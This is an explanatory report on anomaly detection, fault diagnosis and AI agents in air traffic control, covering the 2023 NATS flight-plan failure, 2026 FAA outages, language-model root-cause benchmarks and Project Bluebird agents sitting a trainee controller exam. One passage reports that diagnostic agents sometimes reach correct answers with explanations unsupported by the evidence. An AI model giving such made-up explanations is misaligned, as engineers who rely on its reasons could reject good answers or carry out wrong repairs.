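This example assumes that the correlation r between altitude and speed is 0.9, because high aircraft are usually fast and low ones slow. An aircraft that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both altitude and speed has a distance of 1.5. A second aircraft that is just as fast but 1.5 standard deviations below average in altitude has a distance of 6.7. Both aircraft pass a range check on each value, but the monitor can flag the second because its distance is much larger.

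This works because the unusual combination breaks a relationship between two values, but some dangerous combinations break no such relationship. For example, controllers at an airport with two parallel runways sometimes switch an arrival from one to the other.

| Runway first assigned | Did the controller switch it? | Aircraft lines up with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | No | Left | Normal |
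| Left | Yes | Right | Normal |
| Right | No | Right | Normal |
| Right | Yes | Left | Normal |
| Left | No | Right | Wrong runway |

In the last row, every value is ordinary and so is every pair of values. For example, aircraft first assigned to the left runway sometimes line up with the right one after a switch, and aircraft that keep their assignment line up with the right runway if that was the one assigned. If the four normal cases are equally common, the correlation between any two columns is zero, and the distance formula extended to three values gives all five rows the same score. A monitor that uses this score can't flag the wrong-runway approach without also flagging the normal ones.

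Comparing the flight with its most similar past flights would work better with only these three values, because no past flight matches the last row. But real systems use many more. Suppose each flight also has 50 other measurements, and usually differs from its nearest match by one unit on each. Its distance from that match is √50, or 7.1. If lining up with the wrong runway adds a difference of two units on another measurement, the distance rises only to √54, or 7.3. Such a small increase is hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between flights.

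A fixed rule can catch the error immediately by checking that the aircraft has lined up with the runway the controller last assigned, but getting the controller's latest instruction into the software is difficult. The U-2's flight plan was probably also an unusual combination of ordinary values. U-2s often flew in the region and other flights used visual flight rules, so a monitor that checked those values separately would probably not have stopped the plan.

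#### Disagreement between models

Another kind of monitor runs several models and measures how much their answers differ. Developers train each model from a different random starting point or on a different part of the data. The models should give similar answers in situations with plenty of training data, but may disagree where there was little, because each has to extrapolate.

For example, five models might predict that an aircraft will be at 11,900, 12,000, 12,000, 12,000 and 12,100 feet in two minutes. The average is 12,000 feet and the standard deviation is about 63 feet. For another aircraft, near a storm, they might predict 9,000, 11,000, 12,000, 13,000 and 15,000 feet. The average is again 12,000 feet, but the standard deviation is 2,000 feet, so a controller shouldn't rely on that average.

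However, models can agree and all be wrong. Five models trained on 2019 traffic would probably all have predicted in spring 2020 that departures would level off at 24,000 feet, as they did in the training data. Controllers no longer restricted that climb, so the predictions would have agreed closely but been wrong. Five models that receive the same false position for an aircraft may also agree on where it is going, since nothing in their input is obviously strange.

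Combining the two methods with independent checks such as radar would catch more failures than either method alone. But the score for such a monitor depends on which unfamiliar cases researchers choose to test, as it does for anomaly detectors. A monitor that recognises every airliner stopped in mid-air may still miss a slow drift or a wrong runway. Developers also have to set a threshold for flagging flights, and in a large storm a sensitive monitor could correctly flag nearly every flight and return them all to the controller at once.

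ASDE-X already had part of what a monitor needs, a measure of its own confidence. That confidence was too low to form tracks for the vehicles on taxiway D, so the system gave no alert. It could also have marked the group on the display as vehicles its alerts did not cover. The vehicles began to gather more than a minute before the controller cleared them to cross, so there was time to show the mark, though a controller working two frequencies during an emergency might not have noticed it.

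## Can software work out what has gone wrong?

An alarm alone doesn't tell engineers what to repair. On the night of the nationwide ground stop in November 2026, nobody knew why radar and radio signals were unstable. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said investigators had found no sign of a cyberattack or a rogue AI system but could not yet rule out either, according to The Korea Times' *US to resume flights after air traffic network failure sparks chaos* (2026). An attacker, a faulty router and a software bug can all flood a network with messages, but each needs a different response. Replacing a router, for example, would not stop an attacker.

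### An aircraft disappears from the screen

Suppose an airliner's symbol disappears from a controller's display. At least five causes are possible.

| Cause | Is the aircraft in danger? | A sensible first response |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder failure | Probably not | Ask the pilots to switch to their spare transponder |
| Radar failure | Not immediately | Use another radar and space all flights further apart |
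| Broken data link | Not immediately | Switch to the backup line |
| Software fault | Not immediately | Switch to the backup system |
| Crash | Yes | Alert the rescue services |

Detection is easy here because a program only has to check whether an expected track is missing. Diagnosis is harder because the gap on the screen looks the same in all five cases. A wrong diagnosis can also do harm. If an aircraft has crashed and the controller assumes its transponder failed, the rescue starts late. If an engineer restarts tracking software that was working properly, every other aircraft may disappear from the screen too.

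### Finding faults that explain everything

In model-based diagnosis, engineers describe the equipment's components, how they are connected and what each one does when it is working properly. The software uses this description to predict what the screen should show. If the screen shows something else, the software searches for failures that would explain the difference.

In the example, the transponder replies to the radar, the radar sends a report down the data link, and the tracking software draws the symbol. If the aircraft is flying and these four components work, the symbol must appear. It hasn't appeared, so there are five possible sources of the problem: the aircraft, its transponder, the radar, the link and the software.

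Now suppose a second airliner tracked by the same radar disappears at the same moment. This adds a second group of suspects: the second aircraft, its transponder, and the same radar, link and software. A diagnosis must include at least one suspect from each group. A failure of the radar, the link or the software would be enough by itself. Four pairs of failures would also explain both disappearances, since each aircraft may have crashed or lost its transponder. The program would normally list the single failures first because they require fewer things to go wrong at once.

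If the second airliner stays on the screen instead, the radar and link must be working for at least that flight. Assuming that each either works completely or fails completely, the program can rule out a fault in either. The remaining possibilities are a crash, a transponder failure, or a software fault that affects only one flight.

The program can then work out which observation would distinguish between the remaining causes. Primary radar doesn't need a transponder, so an echo at the expected position would be evidence against a crash. An engineer could next check the raw secondary radar data. If the aircraft's replies are still arriving, the software is losing them.

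The description covers only healthy behaviour, so this method can find a fault nobody has seen before, provided the fault is in a listed component. It also allows for simultaneous faults, although the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of faults. Fifty components have 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

The diagnosis depends on an accurate description of the system. In the November ground stop, signals came and went, so a program that assumed faulty components fail completely could have ruled one out while it was working. The problem also spread from a site in Arkansas to 17 regional centers. A description that left out the network connections between them could not have explained this with a single fault.

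### Ranking the causes

A list of possible causes is more useful if it is in order of probability. A Bayesian network can provide this. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects, and a table that gives the probability of each effect under each cause. The software then works backwards from the effects with Bayes' rule:

P(cause | evidence) = P(evidence | cause) × P(cause) ÷ P(evidence)

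P(cause) is the probability of a cause before anyone looks at the evidence. P(evidence | cause) is the chance of seeing this evidence if that cause is the true one. P(evidence) is the top line of the fraction summed over all the causes. Dividing by it makes the final probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose one aircraft has disappeared from the screen, the other flights from the same radar are still there, and there is no primary echo. The numbers in this table are invented.

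| Cause | Share of past disappearances | Chance that the other flights stay | Chance of no primary echo | Product | Probability now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transponder failure | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.0600 | 46% |
| Radar failure | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.0018 | 1% |
| Broken data link | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.0027 | 2% |
| Software fault | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.0560 | 43% |
| Crash | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.0095 | 7% |

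The products add up to 0.13, and dividing each one by that total gives the last column. The probability of a crash has risen from 1% to 7%. The controller then calls the aircraft and hears nothing. If pilots who are still flying fail to answer 2% of the time, whatever else has gone wrong, the probability of a crash rises to 80%.

But a complete loss of electrical power would silence both the transponder and the radio. If power loss causes one in five transponder failures, the probability of a crash is only 40%, and a transponder failure is again the most probable cause, at 55%. A Bayesian network can include this link with arrows from the power supply to both devices, but only if the designer thinks of the possibility.

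The response shouldn't depend only on the most probable cause. A controller who waited until a crash was the most probable cause before calling the rescue services would wait too long, because a needless call does far less harm than a late one.

In principle, the designer can handle simultaneous faults by giving each component its own probability of failure. Unknown faults are harder, because the five probabilities in the table must add up to 100%. If the true cause is missing from the table, the calculation divides its share among the wrong causes. The designer can add a line for "something else", but will have to guess how common such faults are and what symptoms they produce.

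### Training a program on past faults

Developers can build a fault classifier without a diagram. They label records of past faults with their causes, then train a network to predict the cause from the record. For a vanished aircraft, the input might be the last minute of radar reports and equipment status messages. The network may find clues that an engineer would overlook, such as a pattern of missed replies that precedes a particular transponder fault.

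But it needs many examples, and the most serious faults usually have the fewest. Based on the shares in the table, 10 of every 1,000 disappearances would be crashes, so a classifier that never labelled a disappearance as a crash could be right 99% of the time. A useful test therefore has to report accuracy for each cause separately.

An ordinary classifier chooses from a fixed list of causes. If the fault is of a new kind, the classifier will give it the closest familiar label, sometimes with high confidence. An anomaly score can help by flagging input that differs from the training data. For simultaneous faults, developers can replace the single choice with a separate yes-or-no answer for each cause, but the classifier may still do badly on combinations missing from its training data.

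### The flight plan that stopped the UK's system

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped the automatic processing of flight plans at NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider. The UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, appointed a panel to investigate. The panel's report, *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), describes the failure and the search for its cause.

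The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly, and the airline had filled it in correctly. Eurocontrol, which coordinates traffic flow across Europe, converted it to a standard format, added waypoints (named points along the route) and sent it to NATS. The NATS software then had to extract the part of the route inside UK airspace.

The software found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace, APSOV, and looked for the point where it would leave. The first two candidates, SITET and ETRAT, were waypoints that Eurocontrol had added. The software accepted only points from the airline's original plan, so it rejected both. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software matched the two and calculated that the flight would leave UK airspace long before entering it.

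This was impossible, so the software shut itself off from the controllers' system to avoid sending them corrupt data. The backup took over, received the same plan and did the same thing. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds. They had separate power supplies and separate rooms but ran identical software, because NATS intended the backup mainly for hardware failures.

Something similar may have happened in the US that January, when the FAA's system for sending safety notices to pilots failed. Technicians switched to a backup, but it used the same damaged data and also failed, according to an unnamed source in Fortune's *FAA says computer failure that grounded thousands of flights was caused by* (2023).

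Duplicate codes are common. More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another waypoint. The failure also required a particular arrangement of waypoints near the UK exit, so the software had processed over 15 million plans without encountering it. NATS had asked for software that could handle duplicates, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, missed the necessary logic when writing the code. NATS later discovered that the 2018 version had contained a different check, which would have sent this plan to a person and continued processing the rest. That check disappeared when the supplier rewrote the software in 2021.

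Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the 700 to 800 that the software typically handled at busy times. NATS therefore had to restrict flights. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75–100 million, though NATS reported no safety incidents as a direct result.

#### Four and a half hours to find one message

| Local time | Time since failure | What happened |
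|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | 0:00 | The plan arrives and both systems stop. |
| 08:59 | 0:27 | The engineer on site tries to restart the software. |
| 09:06 | 0:34 | A specialist on call at home starts helping remotely. |
| 11:47 | 3:15 | The specialist arrives to carry out a full restart. |
| 11:53 | 3:21 | NATS contacts one of its design experts. |
| 12:32 | 4:00 | The stored flight plans run out. |
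| 12:39 | 4:07 | The supplier joins a call. |
| 12:58 | 4:26 | The supplier tells the engineers how to isolate the message. |
| 14:27 | 5:55 | Automatic processing resumes. |

Restarting didn't help because the separate message switch that delivered the plans kept each one at the front of its queue until the processing software confirmed receipt. The software stopped before it could confirm this plan, so the switch sent it again at every reconnection. Each system worked as its designers intended, and anyone who examined only one of them could easily miss the fault.

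The review lists several other reasons for the delay. The design expert didn't recognise the fault message in the log, the engineers lacked clear documentation of how the systems were connected, and NATS followed a procedure of calling in more specialised engineers one level at a time. The specialist also needed an hour and a half to reach the site on a public holiday.

Frequentis Comsoft estimates it found the solution within 30 minutes of the first call. It told the panel that NATS's engineers could not reasonably have found the cause without its help. It also said that the engineers' earlier work let it rule out several possibilities quickly, so calling at 09:00 might not have produced an answer by 09:30.

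#### Which method would have been faster?

A model-based program might have found the cause much sooner if its description of the system had included the message switch. Two machines with separate power supplies had both stopped within about 20 seconds, which suggests a shared cause, most obviously the software or the incoming data. Reconnecting the machines while holding back the queued messages would have tested in minutes whether the incoming data was the cause.

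NATS, however, lacked this description. In its own investigation, it wrote that the complexity of its systems and their regular upgrades made an up-to-date map "effectively impossible". NATS called this a minor finding, but the panel thought it was a major one. A diagnostic program with an old map could have sent the engineers in the wrong direction.

Applying Bayes' rule would have made better use of the failed restarts. Suppose a restart clears a temporary fault nine times out of ten, but never clears a bad message waiting in the queue. Even if a temporary fault had at first seemed 100 times as probable as a bad message, three failed restarts would make the bad message ten times as probable as the temporary fault. The program would have to include a bad message in its list of possible causes.

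A trained classifier would probably have been the least useful. It could have learned to recognise failing hardware, but no previous plan had caused this failure, so it would have had no examples of it to learn from.

The simplest method might have been a short fixed rule. If the software had recorded the last plan it received before each shutdown and compared the records, the same flight would have appeared every time. This would not have explained the two DVLs, but it would have shown the engineers which message to remove.

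NATS argued that stopping was the safest option because the software couldn't tell whether one flight plan was bad or many were. Trying the next plan would have helped to show which. The supplier pointed out that skipping a message can corrupt later updates to the same flight, so the software would have had to set those updates aside too. The panel still concluded that the design should have isolated the bad plan.

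NATS would have needed a diagnosis within about two hours to avoid most of the restrictions. After that, staff could no longer keep up manually with changes to the flights already in the stored data.

### The backup that had already failed

On 21 September 2026, the main telecommunications circuit failed at the FAA facility in Philadelphia that also handles Newark traffic. The backup fiber line was already broken because of an unrelated fault. Bedford said the FAA learned of the break only when the system tried to switch to the backup, according to Travel Noire's *How A Cut Fiber-Optic Cable Helped Disrupt Thousands Of Flights Across America*. Newark went about eight hours without arriving commercial flights, and by that night airlines had delayed or cancelled about 9,500 flights across the US.

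When an idle backup line breaks, controllers lose neither radar nor radio, so a program that looks for anomalies in either has nothing to detect. The fault is fairly simple to diagnose once the main circuit fails, but by then it is too late to prevent the outage.

The remedy is to keep testing the backup line. If technicians test it once every 30 days, a break will stay hidden for 15 days on average. An automatic test signal every minute cuts that to 30 seconds. The technicians could then repair the backup, or at least postpone any risky work on the main line.

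Dallas also lost both its main and secondary data paths in an outage a year earlier. The FAA said its contractor L3Harris had failed to make sure the backup arrangements worked properly, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. But even a good test has limits, since the UK's backup system would probably have passed a test with ordinary flight plans on the morning it failed.

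### Language-model agents and broken computer systems

The methods described so far need a diagram, a table of probabilities or a large set of labelled faults. An agent based on a language model can start with less. It reads logs and status messages, writes its own database queries, and chooses which data to examine next.

Researchers test such agents on recorded failures in computer systems, usually web services made up of many small programs that call one another. A fault in one program causes errors in others, and the agent has to name the component where the trouble started.

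Early results were poor. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the best model at first solved about 11% of the 335 failures in the OpenRCA collection. In *ITBench*, Jha and colleagues (2025) reported that agents resolved 11.4% of the scenarios that involved keeping computer services running.

Scores have since risen. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) introduced a 59-task version of that benchmark. An agent that misses any true cause scores zero. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its answers that are correct, so naming both of two true causes and one component that wasn't at fault earns two thirds. The best model scored 47% in May 2026. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. The scoring differs from the original benchmark's, so the rise from 11% isn't a direct measure of progress.

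Investigating for longer didn't necessarily help. In the May results, one model took an average of 83 steps per task and scored 30%, while another took 31 steps and scored 46%. Models that investigated too much tended to add symptoms to their list of causes.

#### Do agents need a fixed procedure?

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of diagnostic software on 90 failures from eight public collections, measuring how often the first answer was a true cause.

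| Approach | First answer correct |
|---|---|
| Language models free to choose how to investigate or reason | 65–77% |
| Published agents with partly fixed procedures | 16–53% |
| Statistical and causal methods without a language model | 6–39% |
| Random guessing | 5.5% |

The ranges for the language-model approaches are averages over three mid-priced models. Stronger models did better. The most accurate run got 80 of the 90 failures right (88.9%), taking 277 seconds per case. Another run got 77 right, taking 45 seconds per case.

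One failure resembles the vanished aircraft. In an online shop, a program called cart could no longer reach a program called inventory. Inventory produced no errors because it was receiving no requests. The best statistical method scored measurements by how far they rose, so it ranked inventory's collapsing request count second to last out of 373. One published agent followed the chain of calls from the first alert and stopped at cart, which had the visible errors. Another followed a procedure that did not include reading the logs. The agents that could choose their own steps searched the logs, found that inventory was refusing cart's connections, and correctly named inventory as the source of the failure.

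Bi and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't prove that the fixed procedures caused the lower scores. They suggest offering procedures to an agent as optional guidance. That seems sensible for air traffic control. Engineers have good reasons for many of their procedures, but the UK case shows that following one too rigidly can cause problems.

The agents were also inconsistent. With the weakest model, they solved 32–36% of the failures in only one or two of three attempts. With a stronger model, this fell to 7–8%. An engineer who gets different answers to the same question will need another way to choose between them.

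#### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An agent may also find the right cause by luck. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier benchmarks label only the cause, not the path from the cause to the symptoms. An agent can therefore score well by recognising a familiar pattern. The new benchmark labels each step of the path, and *DataTrace* (2026) reports that it revealed many correct answers that lacked proper support in the evidence.

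An agent's explanation matters more in a control facility than in a benchmark, because an engineer can't look up the right answer during an outage and has to judge the agent by its reasons. If the agent identifies the correct router but gives a made-up explanation, the engineer may reject a good answer or carry out the wrong repair.

*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) cites a study that ran five models on OpenRCA and sorted their failures into twelve types. The most common types persisted in the more capable models, and better prompts alone didn't fix them.

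### How much carries over to air traffic systems?

The ground network is the closest match to a web service, because its flight-plan software, message switches and routers keep logs and pass data to one another. An agent with access to both UK systems might have noticed that the same plan preceded every shutdown. With only the flight-plan software's log, it might have blamed that software, as one published agent blamed cart. NATS requested additional logs at 12:26, nearly four hours into the failure, so giving an agent the right records in advance would be a large part of the work.

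The benchmark cases are also simpler than real outages. Bi and colleagues told every agent when the failure occurred and gave it a list of components that could be at fault. They left out cases with several faults, incomplete data, or no evidence of the fault in the records. These exclusions make the comparison fair, but they also rule out cases like 21 September, when two faults occurred together and a construction crew caused one of them. An unanswered case scored zero, the same as a wrong answer, so agents lost nothing by guessing. In a control facility, answering "cause unknown" can be much safer than confidently naming the wrong cause.

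A diagnostic method that succeeds on one system may not succeed on another. *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* (Hu, 2026) chose between methods using their results on other systems, then tested the chosen method on a system that had been left out. The chosen method was the worse one for up to 5 of 11 such systems, by as much as 24.8 percentage points. These were all ordinary computer systems. Air traffic networks mix new equipment with decades-old hardware, so a buyer would need results from the actual network.

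Most benchmarks also require an agent to name faulty components, but some failures come from two components that work properly on their own, so naming just one gives only part of the cause. The UK software and its message switch were one such pair. L3Harris blamed the November ground stop on an incompatibility between two types of router, according to KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says*, but the FAA had not independently confirmed this at the time of the report.

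Still, a partial diagnosis can be enough to restore service. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking a radio site in El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, while officials didn't know the root cause. The FAA also switched off one function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution. Finding the source of a flood of traffic is close to what the benchmarks measure, and is probably the best early use for an agent of this kind. The agent could suggest which sites to block, and an engineer could check the traffic from each one before blocking it.

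The agent would be much less useful to a controller who has just lost an aircraft from the screen. It may have little more than a few missing radar replies to work from, and it takes 45 seconds, while the controller can call the pilots in five.

### Separating the suggestion from the decision

One way to use a language model without trusting its judgment is to have other software check its suggestions. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works this way, built by MSBAI, a company in Los Angeles. Trained models suggest actions and predict what will happen, a rules engine compares each important action with fixed limits, and validated physical calculations take precedence over both. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a model's own confidence can't replace these checks, because it has the same blind spots as the model.

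Their system detects anomalies by measuring the gap between its forecast and what happens next, much as the sequence models for ADS-B do. The gap doesn't identify the cause, but the same division of work could also work for diagnosis. A language model might propose that the vanished aircraft has a failed transponder, and a model-based program could then check whether that failure explains everything on the screen. The program would reject complete radar failure as an explanation if other flights tracked by the same radar were still visible.

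Such a check can't always identify the cause. A transponder failure and a software fault might both explain the evidence, and the checking program relies on assumptions of its own. The UK flight-plan software was conventional, had been through a thorough safety process and had handled 15 million plans before one exposed the missing logic.

The evidence for GURU is also uneven. Its developers say their strongest results come from airflow simulation and space operations. They present their airspace work mainly as a test of whether the same design can transfer to a new field, and write that their applications are not "equally mature certification demonstrations". An air traffic control provider would need to see GURU diagnose faults in operational equipment, including faults its developers did not choose.

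## How do AI agents perform when they control simulated traffic?

Software that instructs aircraft must detect a problem, find its cause and choose a safe response while managing the rest of the traffic. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) write in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that no system in use makes these decisions for controllers. The closest they found was ARGOS, a Eurocontrol prototype that relied on rules of thumb and was not yet in operation.

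They blame the slow progress partly on research that simplifies the task to suit a chosen technology. For example, an agent that only has to keep aircraft apart may score very well without learning to deliver each one to the next sector at an agreed altitude, which controllers also have to do.

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, gave its agents a version of the exam that NATS sets for trainee controllers.

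### An exam for trainee controllers

New NATS trainees take a five-month Basic course. They study in a classroom and work through about 30 practice exercises in a simulator, where staff play the pilots. The exercises use Medway, a fictional sector designed to resemble real en-route airspace. Trainees then take exam exercises they haven't seen before.

Bluebird's researchers rebuilt these exercises in a digital twin, a simulation of real airspace built from operational data and checked against it. Developers could run their agents on the 30 or so practice exercises as often as they liked, but the researchers held back three 30-minute exam exercises.

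An instructor watches each exam run, writes a report and grades four areas:

- safety
- controlling, which includes giving accurate and timely instructions
- planning
- coordination, which means meeting agreements with neighbouring sectors about where and at what level each aircraft will arrive

The instructor marks each area as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor then reads the reports from all three runs and gives each area a final grade of satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate has to be satisfactory in every area to pass. There is no fixed pass mark. Candidates rarely fail for a small, isolated error, but they can fail for a repeated one.

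This method depends on instructors' judgment, so Carvell and colleagues checked whether instructors agree. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 scenarios, some controlled by human trainees and some by agents. The average Spearman correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means two instructors ranked the scenarios in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.64.

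The second figure adds little to the first, because the two measures are closely related:

W = (1 + (m − 1) × r) ÷ m

Here m is the number of instructors and r is the average Spearman correlation. With seven instructors and an r of 0.59, W is 0.65.

Agreement was clearly lower when the researchers shuffled the grades at random, so the original agreement wasn't due to chance. Instructors graded agents about as consistently as they graded trainees. The correlation was 0.59, which Carvell and colleagues call strong, but two instructors could still disagree about a particular run. A change of one grade in one run therefore means little without the written reasons for it.

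### Hawk and Falcon

Carvell and colleagues report results for two agents.

Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers, talking to instructors and studying the training materials. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and gets them to their cruising levels sooner. Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next instruction.

Falcon plans each aircraft's whole path through the sector as a series of points and altitudes. It uses an evolutionary method, which creates many variations of a plan, scores them for safety and efficiency, and bases the next variations on the best ones. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon first looks for the most efficient plan for that aircraft alone and identifies other aircraft it might conflict with. It then adds any aircraft that might conflict with those others, and plans for the group together.

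Neither agent chooses instructions using machine learning in the usual sense, so the field's most carefully published results provide little evidence of how a trained network would perform.

| Agent and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
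| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

Falcon did well at coordination because its developers strictly required every plan to reach the agreed exit conditions. But it tended to choose highly optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable techniques that the college teaches, which counted against it in controlling.

In January, three of Hawk's aircraft missed their exit levels, one by so much that it affected two other sectors. The developers then changed the rules so that Hawk identified conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position in advance. In August, every aircraft in all three exercises reached its agreed level. The assessor's comments describe specific errors that had disappeared, which makes the improvement more convincing than the grades alone would.

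However, the paper mentions only one set of three exam exercises. If Hawk was tested on the same ones both times, its developers had seven months to work on mistakes that an instructor had described to them in detail. The August result would be weaker evidence of how Hawk handles unfamiliar traffic. Testing Hawk on new exercises would remove this doubt.

Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) write in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* that the August result puts Hawk close to a passing grade. That is fair by the number of areas passed, but the one remaining area is safety. Even a pass would only match a trainee at the first simulator exams, who still has advanced training ahead.

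### Keeping aircraft apart and ensuring separation

Falcon failed on safety. The assessor found that no two aircraft got too close in any exercise, but that there were "multiple scenarios where safety was not ensured". Hawk's assessor also found that it kept aircraft apart throughout, but noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation in 90 minutes of traffic, or about one failure every 15 minutes. It is unclear from the paper which of Hawk's two rounds this comment describes.

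To ensure separation, a controller gives instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller gives no more. The instructions must also allow for changes in the weather, pilots who respond slowly and other uncertainties.

Suppose aircraft A is at 30,000 feet and wants to climb to 36,000. Aircraft B will cross A's path at 33,000 feet, and the two will be within five miles of each other in three minutes. An agent predicts that A will climb at 2,000 feet a minute. The agent could clear A straight to 36,000 feet, or hold it at 32,000 until B has passed.

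| What happens | A's position after three minutes if cleared to 36,000 feet | A's position after three minutes if cleared to 32,000 feet |
|---|---|---|
| A climbs at 2,000 feet a minute | 3,000 feet above B | 1,000 feet below B |
| A climbs at 1,200 feet a minute | 600 feet above B, a loss of separation | 1,000 feet below B |
| A climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, and B loses cabin pressure and starts an emergency descent | Above B, out of its way | In B's path |

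If A climbs as predicted, both plans keep the aircraft apart, and a program that counts only losses of separation would score them equally. An instructor would mark down the first plan because it depends on A's rate of climb. A controller might notice that A is climbing slowly and turn it away, but that requires a working radio, a quick response from the pilots and a controller who isn't busy elsewhere. The second plan requires none of these, but A burns more fuel because it spends a few minutes at a lower altitude.

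This part of the exam is the most relevant to abnormal situations, because instructors marked agents down for plans that would have failed if something had gone wrong, even though nothing did. An agent that ensures separation needs less skill at detecting some anomalies, because a failed radio or a slow climb doesn't immediately put anyone in danger.

This technique works when each aircraft follows its last instruction. In the last row, B has to descend instead, and the more cautious plan puts A in the worse place. An agent would then have to recognise the emergency and move A within seconds. The technique can also fail when an aircraft broadcasts the wrong position, because it may be much closer to another aircraft than it appears.

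Another Bluebird agent, Mallard, has a built-in check of this kind. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) explains that before Mallard chooses a plan, it simulates all the aircraft in its sector and those due to enter it within 15 minutes. It repeats the simulation with random variations in how the plan unfolds. Each repetition runs for 15 minutes with no further instructions, in case communications are lost.

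An airliner at 480 knots covers 120 nautical miles in that time, so this is a demanding test. It should catch the slow climb in the example if the random variations include one, but not the emergency descent unless the developers add that to the simulation. Carvell and colleagues plan to put Mallard through the exam once it is mature.

### What the exam left out

In 15 workshops, controllers and instructors helped the researchers decide which parts of the course to keep. They dropped some that would complicate the engineering and weren't central to keeping aircraft apart. Several of the dropped parts would matter a great deal in an abnormal situation.

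The agents sent instructions as text from a fixed list, not by voice, and could send several at once, whereas a controller has to speak to one pilot at a time. They also didn't have to check that pilots read instructions back correctly. Blocked radio calls were part of the sequence of events in the Washington and LaGuardia accidents, but agents in this exam could not have encountered one.

The agents also didn't have to verify the identity of aircraft arriving from another unit or the altitude their transponders send, as trainees learn to do. Handling aircraft without a working transponder was also out of scope, and the twin represents these aircraft as if they had one. Wind was only partly in scope, and researchers could switch it off for agents that weren't ready for it.

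The paper's appendix lists all the objectives. The closest they come to covering abnormal situations is saying that an agent should identify hazards, such as an aircraft straying from its route, and respond to situations that could become unsafe. None of them mentions emergencies, equipment failure or storms.

The exam also doesn't seem to have tested how agents cope with aircraft that perform unexpectedly. The twin can randomly vary climb rates, speeds and pilots' delays, but for the exam it imitated the college's simulator. Carvell and colleagues describe scenarios with more realistic variation as a future step.

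The twin can already represent some abnormal events. Its simulated pilots can misunderstand an instruction. Researchers can also create a radio failure, an intruder in the airspace or a loss of cabin pressure, but they have to set up each one by hand, according to Pepper and colleagues. Pepper and colleagues accept that a full safety evaluation would include such rare events, but they report no results from such an evaluation. Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, says in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI* that the team is now adding simulated weather to see how an agent copes with bad conditions.

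Storms could strain an agent's processing power as well as its judgment. Cannon says one agent, which he doesn't name, could not plan far ahead and still respond in real time during the exam. The team shortened its look-ahead, but it then struggled with long-term planning and failed. He attributes the failure to processing power, not the agent's method. But an agent that plans for groups of aircraft together has more to calculate when a storm forces many flights through one gap, because each aircraft affects more of the others. Faster code will help, and a test in crowded, stormy airspace would show whether it helps enough.

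### What controllers made of the agents

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching the agents Hawk and Falcon run a simulated sector. The display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its decision. For Falcon, it also showed the planned paths.

The marks made some errors easy to diagnose. In one case, Hawk treated two aircraft as a potential conflict because the one behind was faster, but it was only 12 knots faster. At that difference, the gap closes by one mile every five minutes, and the controllers said the aircraft had never really been relevant. This error is much like a false alarm, but an agent in control can act on it and give unnecessary instructions.

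In another case, Hawk kept directing an aircraft by headings when the controllers thought it should have returned to its route. They called this over-controlling. It could also be a problem if the radio failed, because an aircraft on an assigned heading needs another instruction before it can rejoin its route.

Controllers got more information from Falcon's plans but found them harder to interpret. They often judged both agents to be below the standard of good controlling, and they became more negative with each repeated mistake. These are preliminary findings from an ongoing study, and the short paper doesn't give the number of controllers. The findings do fit the exam results, where both agents kept aircraft apart in ways that instructors disliked.

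An agent could also be useful working with a human controller. *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) describes two arrangements. The agent could control the sector while a controller supervises, or the controller could stay in charge and accept or reject the agent's suggestions. The exam tested neither, since no human could step in. The first arrangement also raises a practical problem in the UK, where controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling to keep their approval for a sector.

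### Historic traffic and the planned live trial

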